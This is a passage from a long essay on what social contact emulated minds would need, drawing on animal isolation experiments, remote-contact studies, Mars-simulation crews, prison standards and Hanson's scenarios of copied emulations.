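An emulation can be surrounded by others and still be isolated if its operator leaves out the inputs its brain uses to detect them. Something like this happens to zebrafish born without a working lateral line, the organ that lets a fish feel its neighbours' movements through the water. Venuto, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Alone in a crowd*, raised such fish in groups and counted the neurons producing a hormone that rises with company. They found about 10 per fish, compared with 30 in normal fish. Complete isolation lowered the hormone further, so the fish must have had some other way to sense their companions. But Venuto and colleagues conclude that the fish experienced a form of isolation even in a group.

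An emulated mouse with good simulated hearing and smell but no sense of touch would probably be in a similar position. An operator might easily miss this, since a virtual cage full of mice looks sociable on screen whether or not the mice can feel each other.

It is less clear what an emulated human would need. People can talk, and they rely on sight much more than mice do, so a voice or a face may do for them some of what touch does for a mouse. But nobody has shown that people can do without touch, so the cautious choice is to include it.

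The input a brain needs to register company may be quite simple. *Visual recognition of social signals by a tectothalamic neural circuit* describes neurons in young zebrafish that respond to a dot moving in bursts at about the rate young fish swim, but hardly respond to one that glides steadily. An operator might therefore be able to trigger such a detector without building a realistic companion, which would make company easier to provide and to fake.

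### When the signal goes quiet

The brain's signal for a need can go quiet while the need is still unmet, as happens with hunger. Certain neurons in the hypothalamus become more active as an animal goes without food. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* explains that these neurons go quiet within seconds of the animal seeing or smelling food, often before it has taken a bite. They stay quiet for tens of minutes only if the gut signals that food has arrived, according to *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*. The first response works like a forecast of eating. An animal that could only smell food would starve, even if the smell repeatedly quieted these neurons.

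A soft tunnel may affect a lonely mouse the way the smell of food affects a hungry one. Gentle touch usually means that another mouse is there, so the brain can treat it as a sign of company. How long the effect lasts doesn't show whether this explanation is right. The isolation neurons must have become active again within about half an hour of the researchers removing the tunnels, because the team identified them by their activity at that point. But they also become active again soon after a cagemate leaves after a short visit.

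Inhibiting the isolation neurons directly can reduce the drive to seek company without providing any. Ten minutes of inhibition with light reduced a mouse's social rebound after isolation. In an emulation, an operator could do the same with a line of code, and a monitor that tracked only those neurons would indicate that the mouse was content. Permanently editing an emulation to tolerate isolation would be a different remedy. The signal could also fade because the mouse's set-point for social contact had dropped after months alone.

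One could object that only the signal matters for software. An emulated mouse has no practical use for calories or other mice, so perhaps it isn't missing anything once its isolation neurons are quiet.

This is partly right, since the bad feeling is a large part of what is wrong with isolation, and stopping it does some good. But company does more than quiet these neurons. A reunion also releases dopamine in a region involved in reward, and living in a group keeps up the production of amylin. For young mice, company also seems to prevent a later fear of others. A faithful emulation would inherit all of these effects. It is therefore safer to count the need as met only when the emulation's brain and later behaviour look like those of an animal that has had real company. The operator would have to check several measures over a long period, and even good results would not show whether the emulation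 had been in contact with another mind.

### One mouse, three inputs

Suppose an operator runs an emulation of one female mouse and can give it a partner behind a mesh, a partner it can move around with freely, or a soft surface. If the emulation is faithful, experiments on living mice suggest how it would respond, though those experiments used different strains and left some gaps.

| Input | Social rebound | Isolation neurons | Amylin |
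|---|---|---|---|
| Partner behind a mesh | About as large as after living alone | No recordings | Gone after six days |
| Soft surface | Reduced | Over 90% inhibited | No test |
| Full partner | Satisfied in about an hour | Inhibited | Maintained by living in a group |

A mouse separated from its companion by a mesh would be isolated by both measures that researchers have tested, even though the operator could truthfully say that it had a sentient companion at all hours. This is fairly easy to fix in an emulation, where the mesh is only a rule about which signals get through. The operator would have to simulate touch and let the two animals reach each other.

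The soft surface would do well on a monitor that tracked only the isolation neurons, but less well on one that also tracked the reunion neurons, since about two-thirds of those did not respond to the tunnel. It also never approaches the mouse, grooms it or moves away. A soft surface is no substitute for a partner, but it would be better than a bare cage if nothing else were available, for instance while the operator repaired the partner's software. The Essex experts discussed compensatory measures of this kind.

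The two measures differ on how much time with a full partner is enough. Judged by the rebound, an hour together made up for five days alone. But when Fukumitsu and colleagues gave mice that lived alone an awake female for three hours a day over four days, their amylin still disappeared. A warmed dummy mouse and an anaesthetised cagemate on the same schedule also failed to maintain it, but this does not show that the dummy was worse company, since the awake female did no better. Amylin may depend on living together, in which case no daily visit of a few hours would maintain it. If so, an emulated mouse would need far more than the two hours a day that European prisons must offer.

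The operator could also combine the inputs by giving the emulation the sounds and smells of a mouse behind the mesh and stroking it with a soft surface at suitable moments. This would stimulate the main senses that the experiments tested, without another animal that could respond freely. If the rebound disappeared and the amylin stayed, mice would seem to need only the right sensations. If the amylin disappeared anyway, they would probably also need the interaction itself, in which each mouse responds to what the other has just done.

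## Humans reached through an interface

When a human visitor talks to an emulation, a program turns the visitor's voice into activity in the emulation's hearing neurons, and turns the emulation's commands to its vocal muscles into sound. Such a visit can never literally be "direct rather than mediated", so human visitors can count only if the Essex requirement has another reasonable reading.

### What "direct" is for

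Taken literally, "reached through an interface" also describes some contact between people who have bodies. A cochlear implant picks up sound with a microphone, processes it and stimulates the hearing nerve through electrodes, so everything its user hears from a friend across the table passes through a device. Few people would say this makes the friend's company indirect in any way that matters.

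On a functional reading, a channel is a barrier to the extent that it removes something contact needs, such as the other person's face, voice or touch, or the timing of each person's responses to the other. This reading makes better sense of the mouse experiments, in which a partition isolated mice because it kept them from touching freely.

The two readings agree about most of the cases that worried prison reformers, such as surveillance cameras and shouting through walls. They disagree about glass screens and video calls, which do not count as meaningful contact at all on the literal reading. On the functional reading, each is a partial barrier because it removes touch but preserves most other aspects of contact.

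For an emulation running at about human speed, the main options compare roughly as follows.

| Channel | Face | Voice | Touch | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | No | No | No | Loose |
| Recorded video | Yes | Yes | No | Lost |
| Voice call | No | Yes | No | Kept |
| Video call | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly kept |
| Shared virtual scene | If the visitor's equipment tracks it | Yes | If the operator models it | Mostly kept |

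A functional rule is easier to bend than a literal one. An inspector can see at once whether two people are in the same room, but a prison governor could argue at length that a tablet removes only touch. Prisons should probably keep the literal rule for that reason, and because they can do better than a tablet by sending somebody to the cell. Nobody can enter a computer to visit an emulation. A video call and a text box therefore both fail the literal rule, which gives the operator no reason to prefer the video call. The functional rule does give a reason, provided that it also requires the operator to use the fullest channel it can reasonably run, even when a poorer one is cheaper.

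Direct contact may also protect a conversation from tampering. Nobody can edit what two people say to each other in a cell, but the operator of an interface could cut a visitor's warning or make an angry voice sound calm without either party knowing. A channel that alters what people say is a barrier even if it carries faces, voices and touch perfectly.

### Four hours with a phone

The most useful experiment on how much of the need for company a partial channel can meet is reported in *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning* (Tomova, Towner and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 40 adolescents aged 16 to 19 with active social lives, who each spent three and a half to four hours alone in a room on two different days. On one day they had puzzles, books and crafts but no contact with anyone. On the other they could also use their phones, tablets and laptops.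 About half had the devices on the first of these days. Participants took the same tests on both days and on an earlier day without isolation, which served as the baseline.

Loneliness rose by about 0.6 standard deviations on the day with devices and 1.0 on the day without. Positive mood fell by the same amount on both days. Boredom also rose less with devices, which gave access to music and the internet as well as friends, so the smaller rise in loneliness may have come partly from having more to do.

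The results for rewards were more mixed. In one task, participants chose whether to press a button very fast to earn points worth two pence each. After total isolation they decided faster than at baseline or after isolation with devices, which Tomova and colleagues interpret as a stronger pull towards rewards. The difference between the two kinds of isolation was clearest for large rewards that came with pictures of people enjoying each other's company. After isolation with devices, decision times did not differ significantly from baseline, so the devices seem to have prevented much of this effect.

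In another task, participants learned by trial and error which of two slot machines paid out more often. Total isolation made them learn more from wins, but isolation with devices did not. Both kinds of isolation made them learn more from negative social feedback, which was a neutral face instead of the smile shown for a win. The evidence for that change was, if anything, stronger on the day with devices.

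*Increased threat learning after social isolation in human adolescents* (Towner, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) reports how the same 40 adolescents did on a test of threat learning. They saw two coloured shapes, one of which came with a metallic screech half the time. After either kind of isolation, they rated that shape as more unpleasant and more likely to make them anxious than they had at baseline. Some of these ratings stayed high for longer after total isolation, but direct comparisons found no significant difference between the two kinds of isolation. So there is no good evidence that virtual contact prevented the rise.

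The phones could have helped in a way that this test did not reveal. Participants who felt lonelier in total isolation than with devices tended to learn the threat more strongly, while those who felt more bored learned it less strongly. Total isolation raised both loneliness and boredom, so the two effects may have cancelled out. The baseline is also weak because it always came first and participants had a brain scan before the tests that day, so part of the apparent rise may have come from the order of the sessions.

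A phone therefore seems to relieve some loneliness and offset much of the change in reward seeking, but it leaves people more alert to threats and signs of disapproval. This is roughly what we would expect from a partial barrier. An operator who only asked an emulation how lonely it felt could easily overestimate how much its calls helped.

The experiment provides little evidence about voice or video calls, though. Participants spent an average of 47% of their time in virtual contact, but 37 of the 40 used instant messaging, while only three made voice calls and two made video calls. There was also no session with a friend in the room, so the results cannot show how far messaging falls short of meeting in person.

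Direct comparisons of virtual and in-person contact are harder to find. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* (Bell, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 experiment as evidence that virtual support can buffer stress. The experiment compared real-life and virtual support just before a stressful social task. This is encouraging, but helping someone through a brief task is much easier than keeping them company for years.

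### Video visits in prison

Prisons have had to decide about video calls without better experiments to guide them. Many expanded remote contact when they restricted visits during the COVID-19 pandemic. Written standards changed less, and EuroPris' *Human Rights Spotlight* (2023), a briefing from the association of European prison services, still describes meaningful contact as face to face, direct and without barriers.

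The World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT) is closer to the functional reading. Its *Guidance Note 2* recommends that prisons promote video calls as a complement to in-person visits and "only exceptionally a substitute". On this view, a call has value, but less than a visit, and a prison may rely on calls alone only when it has no real alternative.

An emulation would need that exception for its whole life. The quality of the channel therefore matters more than it does in a prison, where the prisoner will eventually meet somebody in person. Nobody knows how many extra hours of contact should be required to make up for a weaker channel, and some losses may be impossible to make up this way. If a brain needs touch, for example, more hours of video will not provide it.

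Unlike a prisoner on a video call, an emulation could feel a visitor's touch. If the visitor wore a glove that tracked their hand movements, the operator could directly stimulate the emulation's touch neurons to match, so it would feel the visitor's hand on its shoulder. The visitor would feel only what the glove could convey in return.

### Why a fifth of a second matters

A video call on a good connection mostly preserves the timing of a conversation, to which people are very sensitive. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) compared ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages, and found that speakers of all of them avoid both talking at once and leaving silences. The average gap before an answer to a yes-or-no question was 0.208 seconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, and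 ranged from almost nothing in Japanese to 0.47 seconds in Danish. Gaps in general may be shorter, since *Human turn-taking development* mentions a more recent analysis of 24 languages with an average of 0.059 seconds.

Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, point out that producing speech takes more than 0.6 seconds. To reply sooner than that after a speaker stops, a listener has to predict how the sentence will end and prepare a reply while it is still going on, so a quick reply is evidence that the listener has been following.

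People seem to treat quick replies as evidence of connection. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* reports that people enjoy conversations with shorter gaps more and feel more connected to their partner. Outsiders who listen to a recording also perceive more connection when researchers have shortened the gaps in it, so the timing itself makes a difference. *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* reports that people who listened well also replied faster. Friends can tolerate silences that strangers find awkward, as the first paper's title indicates, so if a channel has to be slow, an old friend will probably make better use of it than a volunteer.

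Even small delays on a video link can disrupt conversation. In recorded medical appointments, patients and clinicians coped with delays of up to about 0.2 seconds, but from about 0.5 seconds they began to leave silences and talk over each other, according to *Video Consultations Between Patients and Clinicians*. They usually recovered after a syllable or two. People on the call often cannot tell what went wrong. *Using Linguistic Ethnography to Study Video Consultations* describes a nurse who answered a patient in less than 0.2 seconds, as measured at her end, but the patient heard a long silence and prompted her again after she had already started to speak.

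This problem would be far worse for a fast emulation. If it ran at 100 times human speed, a visitor's ten-second sentence would last 1,000 seconds for the emulation, or nearly 17 minutes. The ordinary 0.2-second gap before somebody replies would last 20 seconds.

If the program passed on the sound as it arrived, the emulation would hear about one word every 40 seconds, which it could not recognise as speech. The program could instead store the whole sentence and play it back at the emulation's speed. The emulation would then hear nothing for 17 minutes, followed by ten seconds of talk. Its own ten-second answer would be over in a tenth of a second outside, so the program would have to stretch it out for the visitor. After finishing that answer, the emulation would wait while the visitor listened for ten seconds, paused for 0.2 seconds and spoke for another ten:

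(10 + 0.2 + 10) × 100 = 2,020 experienced seconds, or about 34 minutes.

The visitor would have a pleasant chat with a quick and attentive partner and notice nothing unusual. A recording made on the visitor's side would show normal gaps between replies. But an hour of conversation would take more than four days of the emulation's subjective time. When an emulation runs slower than a human, the visitor does the waiting instead.

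### Slowing the emulation down

The operator could run the emulation at human speed during visits. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) sets out the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning that the processing power an emulation needs is roughly proportional to its speed, while the memory it needs stays about the same. Slowing down from 100 times human speed to human speed would therefore free most of the processors for other uses.

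The main difficulty is time. Suppose the operator adopted the European prison figure of two hours of company a day, counted in days the emulation experiences, and supplied all of it with live human visitors. The emulation would spend its other 22 hours at full speed, which takes 13 minutes outside, and then slow down for a two-hour visit. Visits would fill almost 22 hours of every outside day, so the operator would need visitors in shifts around the clock. The emulation's average speed would fall from 100 to about 11 times human speed. Faster hardware would barely help, because each experienced day would still include two hours at human speed, so the average could never exceed 12.

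Few operators would accept slowing an emulation to human speed for visits, since anyone who runs one at 100 times that speed presumably wants it to run fast. Slowing it would also disrupt its other friendships. During a two-hour visit, companions that stayed at full speed would live through more than eight days without it.

Slowing down makes more sense for occasional visits from people the emulation particularly wants to see. Those visits would still be far apart. A sister who called every week would, by the emulation's clock, call a little more than once every two years.

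### Recorded messages

An operator could also let the emulation exchange recordings with people outside instead of talking live. Each side would still see and hear the other, but not in real time. Space agencies have studied this arrangement because a crew near Mars would have to use it. Radio signals would take up to 22 minutes each way, so the crew would wait about as long for an answer as an emulation at a ratio of 100. NASA imposes similar delays on volunteers in a simulated Mars habitat, and has them record audio logs in response to written questions because two-way conversation is so difficult.

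In the 2019 simulation SIRIUS-19, six people spent 120 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021), in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*, analysed how the crew communicated with mission control. For the first ten days the crew could phone without delay, and they made 320 calls lasting 11 hours in total. From day 11 to day 108, messages took five minutes to arrive in each direction. When live calls resumed for the last ten days, the crew made only 34, lasting an hour and 17 minutes in total.

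The crew also sent fewer video messages, down from about 200 in the first week to 115 to 120 a week towards the end, and over time they mentioned fewer problems and made fewer requests. Supolkina and colleagues call this "detachment", and had also seen it in Mars-500, an earlier simulation in the same chambers. In that study, each side increasingly acted on guesses about the other because neither could get quick confirmation, and both grew dissatisfied with the exchange.

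Months of delay may have made people lose the habit of talking, but there was no comparison crew without a delay, and any crew would have fewer questions about how the equipment works after four months. The researchers also left out private messages for ethical reasons, so the figures cover only contact with a workplace. A crew might stop calling its workplace and still look forward to a recording from home.

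Bell and colleagues surveyed 64 people in five sets of simulated missions lasting 45 to 240 days, including SIRIUS-19. In four of the five sets, crew members rated the support they felt from each of several sources on a scale from 6 to 42. The average was 34.7 for crewmates and 33.4 for family, friends and colleagues outside, compared with 27.3 for the organisation running the mission and 17.9 for the public. Crew members therefore felt almost as much support from people they could reach only through a device as from the people they lived with, which suggests that mediated contact counts for something.

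The ratings fell over time for every source, though least for crewmates. They were also about 0.2 points lower for each minute of delay. This effect is small, and it was not statistically significant when Bell and colleagues averaged all the sources together. Some family calls were live even while other communication was delayed, so the ratings for family do not reflect recordings alone.

A better way of presenting messages may recover some of what the delay removes. *ANSIBLE* (2016) describes a virtual world for isolated crews and the people they left behind. In early results from a simulated Mars habitat, a crew that used it reported feeling closer to others and more satisfied with their relationships than an earlier crew that had only email and recordings. Each condition had only one small crew, so the difference could easily have come from the people involved.

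Recordings, like letters, are best treated as a compensatory measure. They can keep an existing relationship going, but the emulation has to wait a long time for a reply, so they work poorly as the "genuine dialogue" that the Essex experts asked for.

### Partners at the same speed

The remaining option is company that runs at the emulation's own speed, as crewmates do in a simulated spacecraft. Crew members tended to report less stress in the evening on days when they felt more support from each other. Bell and colleagues did not test support from family or mission control separately, so it may also be linked to lower stress. But crewmates are the only people in these missions who can respond immediately at any hour.

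How much an emulation needs such partners depends mainly on its speed ratio. Near a ratio of 1, a human on a good video link or in a shared virtual scene can offer nearly everything except reliable touch, and could plausibly supply most of an emulation's company. At a ratio of 30, a live exchange of ten-second remarks means waits of about ten minutes, the same as the round-trip delay in SIRIUS-19. At 100, human visitors can add a great deal to an emulation's life but cannot realistically provide its daily minimum of contact.

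### Whether a debugging session counts

Whatever speed an emulation runs at, the human it meets most often will probably be an engineer who works for the operator. Suppose the engineer spends two hours on a live video link, at human speed, looking for a fault in the emulation's memory. The engineer reads out lists of words, asks the emulation to repeat them and notes the errors. The channel is good and the session is long enough, but the session fails the Essex rule that contact must not be limited to prison routine, investigation or medical need. Debugging resembles all three, because it is scheduled maintenance, gathers information and treats something like an illness.

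The rule excludes contact that is *limited* to such purposes, so the engineer's job does not disqualify everything they say. Shalev makes the same distinction for guards who stop to chat. If the engineer finishes the word lists and stays to talk about a film for half an hour, that half-hour could count. A reasonable test is whether the emulation can change the subject and get an answer, which it can't do for long, if at all, during the word lists.

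Three features of debugging make this harder to apply than it is in a prison:

- **Small talk can be part of the test.** An engineer may ask how the emulation is feeling to check that its speech or mood is normal. The emulation would have no way of knowing, and the engineer might not be sure either. The operator could reduce the problem by deciding before the session which part is work, and by not using the rest as test data.
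- **Engineers pause things.** If the engineer stops the emulation for five minutes to read a log, the emulation notices no gap. An afternoon of the engineer's time might contain only 20 minutes of conversation from the emulation's side, and those 20 minutes are what should count.
- **Engineers also rerun things.** To find a fault, they may restore the same saved state a dozen times and have the same friendly chat each time. After the final rollback the emulation remembers none of it, and any need for company that the chats relieved returns to its earlier level. The operator should not get credit for contact that it has erased.

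An engineer who spends half an hour chatting with an emulation about a film can still switch the emulation off, so engineers, like other employees, should supply only part of the minimum social contact. The emulation should also be able to end the conversation. A prisoner who is tired of a guard's football talk can turn away, but an emulation can leave a conversation only if the operator has given it a way to close the link.

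## Other emulations and copies of oneself as company

An emulation that runs too fast for human visitors could still have the company of another emulation running at the same speed. Suppose an operator lets two emulated people, a teacher and a geologist, share a virtual room for part of each day. They come from different brains and have never met. Most of the Essex criteria fit this pair better than they fit an emulation and a human visitor, because neither has to slow down or put on a tracking glove to reach the other.

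### Two strangers in one room

The timing criteria are the easiest to meet. A and B can talk for hours, and a ten-second answer takes ten seconds for both of them. Neither notices if the operator pauses the whole room, but if the operator pauses only B, A sees B freeze in mid-sentence, so the contact is not "continuous rather than abrupt".

Emulations don't need to run on the same machine to meet. In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) estimates that two emulations running at 1,000 times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality if their hardware is within 15 kilometres. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to cover that distance and back, which they would experience as a tenth of a second. By the same reasoning, the limit at 100 times human speed is about 150 kilometres.

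Whether A and B are face to face depends on their virtual bodies. Osler argues in *See You Online* that we see a friend's happiness in their smile rather than inferring it. A virtual face can work like this only if it moves as the person's own face would. The operator has the data for that, since an emulated brain still sends commands to facial muscles and software can use them to move a modelled face. A cheaper system might classify A's mood and show one of twenty stock expressions, but B would then see the system's classification of A's mood instead of A's own smile. Touch also depends on the model, but here it can work in both directions, because there is no barrier between A and B unless somebody has programmed one.

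Whether the two show empathy and have genuine dialogue depends on them, as it would in a prison, and the teacher may not care about rocks. Their contact fails the purpose criterion if the operator lets them meet only to work.

The requirement that contact be "human" gives little reason to exclude B for being a program. If an emulation of a person counts as human, B qualifies. If it doesn't, A isn't human either, and there is little reason to think A needs contact with humans rather than with its own kind. Doubts about whether B is conscious apply equally to A. The Essex experts also left their list of partners open, since the list as given by Penal Reform International ends with "or others".

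B does differ importantly from an outside visitor, because the same operator controls both A and B. B can't easily tell anyone outside that A is being mistreated, and the operator could pressure B to pass on what A says. So B can't provide the contact A should have with people who don't answer to the operator. If A runs at a speed that makes human visits impractical, emulations run by somebody else could provide it.

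### Hanson's clans

Hanson gives the most detailed account of how emulations might socialise, but it is conjecture. He applies standard economics and social science to an imagined society in which employers copy their best workers in huge numbers. He conceded to Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the scenario "may not happen", and said that any scenario with at least a one per cent chance deserves a book. He also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. That now looks wrong, since AI has advanced much faster than emulation. This weakens his forecasts about jobs more than those about friendship, which depend mainly on the idea that emulations keep nearly all human desires.

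Robin Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects emulations to trust their clans more than we trust our families, and to share finances and legal liability with them. But he doesn't expect copies to spend much time together. He thinks clans would bond better if their members avoided meeting directly, and that a party or workplace would include only one member of each clan, because two would complicate everyone's relationships. Some emulations would still travel to visit their copies or swap places with them.

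"Spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close, would do most of the work. Many would exist for a task of about an hour. Longer-lived workers would socialize mostly within their teams. In the larger job markets, a team's members would start together, almost never split up, and end or retire together.

Even in a world full of copies, Hanson's emulations mostly make friends with other people. But they can choose their company, whereas an isolated emulation may have no alternative to copies of itself. A copy would be the easiest partner for its operator to provide, because the operator already has the file.

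### Whether a copy is somebody else

Talking with a copy differs from talking to oneself because the two have separate streams of experience from the moment of copying, and neither can feel what the other feels. They can argue, comfort each other and misjudge what the other wants. Like sisters who grew up in one house, they know most of each other's stories but can still have plenty to talk about. A copy can also listen and reply as well as the original could, and it understands what the original has been through better than any stranger. Contact with a copy seems to meet the Essex criteria.

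If the operator seats two exact copies of an emulation opposite each other in a perfectly symmetrical room, with no random noise in either brain, they will behave identically. They will say the same words at the same moment, and neither will be answering the other. A lamp on one side of the room would break the symmetry, but for some time afterwards each could probably guess most of what the other was about to say.

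The first objection to copies as company is the lack of surprise. A new copy has no stories the original hasn't heard and shares its opinions about nearly everything.

A copy also can't offer an outside view. An Oxford University Press (2015) blog post on solitary confinement argues that people maintain their sense of self through interaction, and that the personality can start to disintegrate without the "mirroring effect of others". A copy would confirm the original's mistakes. Suppose an emulation wrongly believes that a sister has stopped calling because she is angry. A different emulation might suggest that the operator has cut the line. A copy that the operator made last week would already share the belief and find the same reasons convincing.

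This is most worrying if the operator makes the copy after a long isolation, because the copy would inherit the original's loneliness and any paranoia the isolation had caused. The operator could avoid this by starting the copy from a state saved before the isolation began. That copy would be in better health, and the original would at least have something to tell it, because the copy would have missed the months of isolation.

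How much two copies can offer each other depends on how far their lives have diverged, for example after the operator copies A at age 40 and the two live apart.

| Time since copying | Part of each life that the other did not share | What each could probably offer |
|---|---|---|
| One day | Less than 0.01% | Comfort, but hardly any news |
| One year | 2.4% | A year of news and mostly the same opinions |
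| Ten years | 20% | Something like a twin with a different career |
| 40 years | 50% | Something like an old school friend |

The percentages probably understate the difference, since people talk mostly about recent events, and one bereavement can change someone more than ten years of routine would. Hanson leaves open whether copies lose their common identity gradually or in steps, though he expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. Any fixed waiting period before a copy counts as company would therefore be fairly arbitrary. A better test would be whether the two can still surprise and correct each other.

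The table also applies only if the copies lead separate lives. Two copies that spend ten years alone in the same room will have nearly the same experiences, so the emulations that depend most on their copies for company will diverge least from them. The operator can prevent this by giving the two different work and different people to meet, but then the copy is no longer the only company. It would be reasonable to count a recent copy as some company, but not enough to meet the whole social floor.

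### When a friend is restored to day 1

Even a good partner can stop being one if the operator resets them. Suppose the operator saves B's state on the morning of day 1, before B meets A. A and B then talk for two hours a day for 30 days. B tells A about a divorce, and they invent a guessing game about minerals. On the evening of day 30, the operator discovers a fault in B and restores the saved state.

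B is back at the morning of day 1 and sees A as a stranger who somehow knows about the divorce. A remembers a friend who looked and sounded exactly like B. They can start the friendship again, but A will already know most of B's stories.

The operator then has to decide how to count the 60 hours. The most sensible rule is to count contact only for the stretch of experience in which it happened. A keeps all 60 hours, having lived through them with a real partner. B also had company during those 30 days, so the operator did not isolate B at the time, but those hours don't count for the restored B, who needs company from now on. Under the same rule, an operator who isolates B for a month and then erases the month has still isolated B, because B suffered during that month and forgetting does not undo the suffering.

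Suppose the operator does this every 30 days, twelve times. A would spend 720 hours with B, and B would never know A for longer than a month. A would get the two hours a day that European prisons must offer. In *A Right to Opportunities for Meaningful Relationships*, Couto asks whether social rights protect only basic social interactions or, as the title suggests, something more ambitious. A would have had the basic interactions but no chance of a lasting friendship. The social floor does not guarantee anyone friends, but it can still forbid an operator to destroy friendships that have formed, which is a much easier duty to meet than providing them.

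Operators should rarely need to go back a whole month. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of experience, so repairing a sudden fault need erase no more than five minutes of memory. If the fault developed slowly, the operator could run the day-1 state separately to look for the cause, and leave the B who knows A running. But that would create another person with needs of their own, at least while the search lasted.

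When a long rollback is unavoidable, B could learn what happened from recordings, but watching them all would take 60 hours, and B still wouldn't remember the friendship. The operator could also roll A back to the same morning, which would put the two on equal terms, but A would lose a month as well and should be able to refuse.

Deletion is worse, because A then has nobody to start again with. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy as "a part of them they choose not to remember" rather than as death. That view may comfort the original, who carries on, but it offers less to a friend who knew only the copy.

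### Company that nobody chose

An operator with two isolated emulations could put them in one room and leave them there. American prisons have tried something similar. The Marshall Project's *The Deadly Consequences of Solitary With a Cellmate* (2016) reports that over 80% of the 10,747 federal prisoners in solitary confinement had a cellmate. At a 2015 Senate hearing, the director of the federal prison system was asked how many people it held in solitary. He replied that it did not practise solitary confinement, because it placed these prisoners with a cellmate.

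At Menard prison in Illinois, two men in "solitary" shared a cell 4 feet 8 inches wide for nearly 24 hours a day, and when one stood the other had to sit. One of them, David Sesson, had warned the guards that he would hurt any cellmate they gave him, and he killed Bernard Simmons within six hours. Ten years earlier, in the same wing, Corey Fox killed a cellmate he had played chess with and introduced to a pen pal, after begging the guards for two months to separate them. Both killers had attacked cellmates before, so these cases are extreme. But Craig Haney, a psychologist who has studied solitary confinement for over 30 years, told The Marshall Project that having to work around another person's habits intensifies the frustration and anger of isolation.

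Officials reply that a cellmate makes suicide less likely, and some evidence supports this. *Risk factors for suicide in prisons* (Zhong, Senior and colleagues, 2021) pooled three studies and found that 71% of prisoners who killed themselves had been in single cells, compared with 32% of other prisoners. The odds of suicide were nearly seven times as high in single cells, although the studies disagreed widely and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about two to twenty. Part of the gap may come from who gets a single cell. *Environmental risk factors for self-harm during imprisonment* (Stephenson, Harris and colleagues, 2025) studied a London prison where the reasons for giving someone a single cell included a high risk of violence and severe trauma.

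A cellmate can also save a life by calling a guard, without being good company. That would help explain why studies of wellbeing are less favourable to cell-sharing. Van Ginneken (2022) found that Dutch prisoners who shared cells reported poorer wellbeing, especially if they would have preferred to be alone. In *Surviving cell-sharing* (Muirhead, Butler and Davidson, 2023), most of the 37 men interviewed in Northern Ireland described sharing as a negative experience. *Behind closed doors* (Muirhead, Butler and Davidson, 2023), a survey of 569 prisoners, suggests that how cellmates get on may matter more than sharing itself.

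Volunteers have trouble with forced company as well. In *Stress relations in socially isolated groups*, Taylor, Wheeler and Altman confined pairs of men for up to eight days, varying their privacy, outside stimulation and expected length of stay. Of the runs, 53% ended early. According to Neuroscience News, 12 crew members at Concordia Station in Antarctica wore proximity sensors for ten months, and those who spent the most time near others reported more conflict and mistrust. With only 12 people, it is hard to tell whether closeness caused the conflict.

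Some of this would not carry over to emulations. A virtual room can be any size and needs no shared toilet, and its software can prevent one occupant from attacking the other. But an emulation could still be trapped with somebody it can't stand, and with no guard to call and no exercise yard, it might never get an hour away. Each emulation should therefore have a private room with a door it can close, which is easy to provide in software.

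Choice of partner matters too. The Essex experts also used Rule 5 of the Mandela Rules to interpret meaningful contact. Under that rule, prisons should minimise the differences between prison life and life at liberty, where people mostly choose whom they spend time with. Muirhead, Butler and Davidson (2020), in *You can’t always pick your cellmate but if you can*, recommend giving prisoners a say in who shares a cell with whom, and van Ginneken recommends single cells for everyone who doesn't prefer to share.

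An operator could let an emulation meet several candidates and change its mind later, but rotating partners on a schedule for variety would be a mistake. Stephenson and colleagues followed 82 male prisoners for three months and found that those who had more changes of cellmate were more likely to harm themselves. The result is weak because it depended on one unusual prisoner, but it gives some reason to let the emulation decide when to change partners.

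### What a made-to-order companion is owed

If two existing but isolated emulations each need two hours of company a day, one two-hour conversation can provide it for both. Where no suitable partner exists, the operator could create one, perhaps by copying a person known to be good company. But a sentient companion also needs contact, and the operator owes it the same minimum amount.

A and the companion can satisfy each other's need, but A is entitled to close the door if A doesn't like the companion. The companion is then alone through no fault of its own, and the operator has to find it somebody else. Forcing A to keep the door open would recreate the shared cell.

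An operator could also meet the companion's floor while giving it a terrible life. To save money, the operator might run the companion only during A's two hours, which takes a twelfth of the computing needed to run it full-time. The companion would notice no gaps. It would experience A's whole year as about a month, all of it spent talking to A, without sleep, privacy or any news of its own. Measured by time in contact, no emulation would have more company. A companion therefore also needs time to itself and other people to meet, both of which require more computing time.

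Brownlee (2012), in *Social Deprivation and Criminal Justice*, includes "interdependent care" in the minimally supportive contact that people need. If that is right, a companion whose only job is to look after A is missing part of that contact, because nobody looks after the companion. A may also lack the chance to be useful to someone else.

Consent would answer part of the objection. Hanson imagines "open-source lovers", emulations that anyone may copy and run as a partner, which would guarantee everyone a relationship of some minimum quality, close to a social floor supplied by volunteers. Each copy would remember having agreed. But the volunteer presumably expected to carry on with their own life, and the copy instead wakes up in a stranger's room. Before copying, the operator should ask volunteers whether they would accept being the one who wakes up there, and should let the copy leave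 if it changes its mind.

A might also make other friends, move to another operator or ask to be switched off, and the companion would still be a person who needs company. An operator should therefore first look for isolated emulations that already exist, including those that other operators run. If it creates a companion anyway, it should set aside enough money at the start to keep that companion running and in company after A has gone.

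## What chatbot trials show about simulated companions

A simulated companion that felt nothing would need no company of its own, and an operator could switch it off without wronging it. No one has tried giving an emulation such a companion. Chatbots are probably the closest thing we have, since they respond to what a person says and can be friendly at any hour. Many people talk to chatbots for company, and researchers have tested how this affects them.

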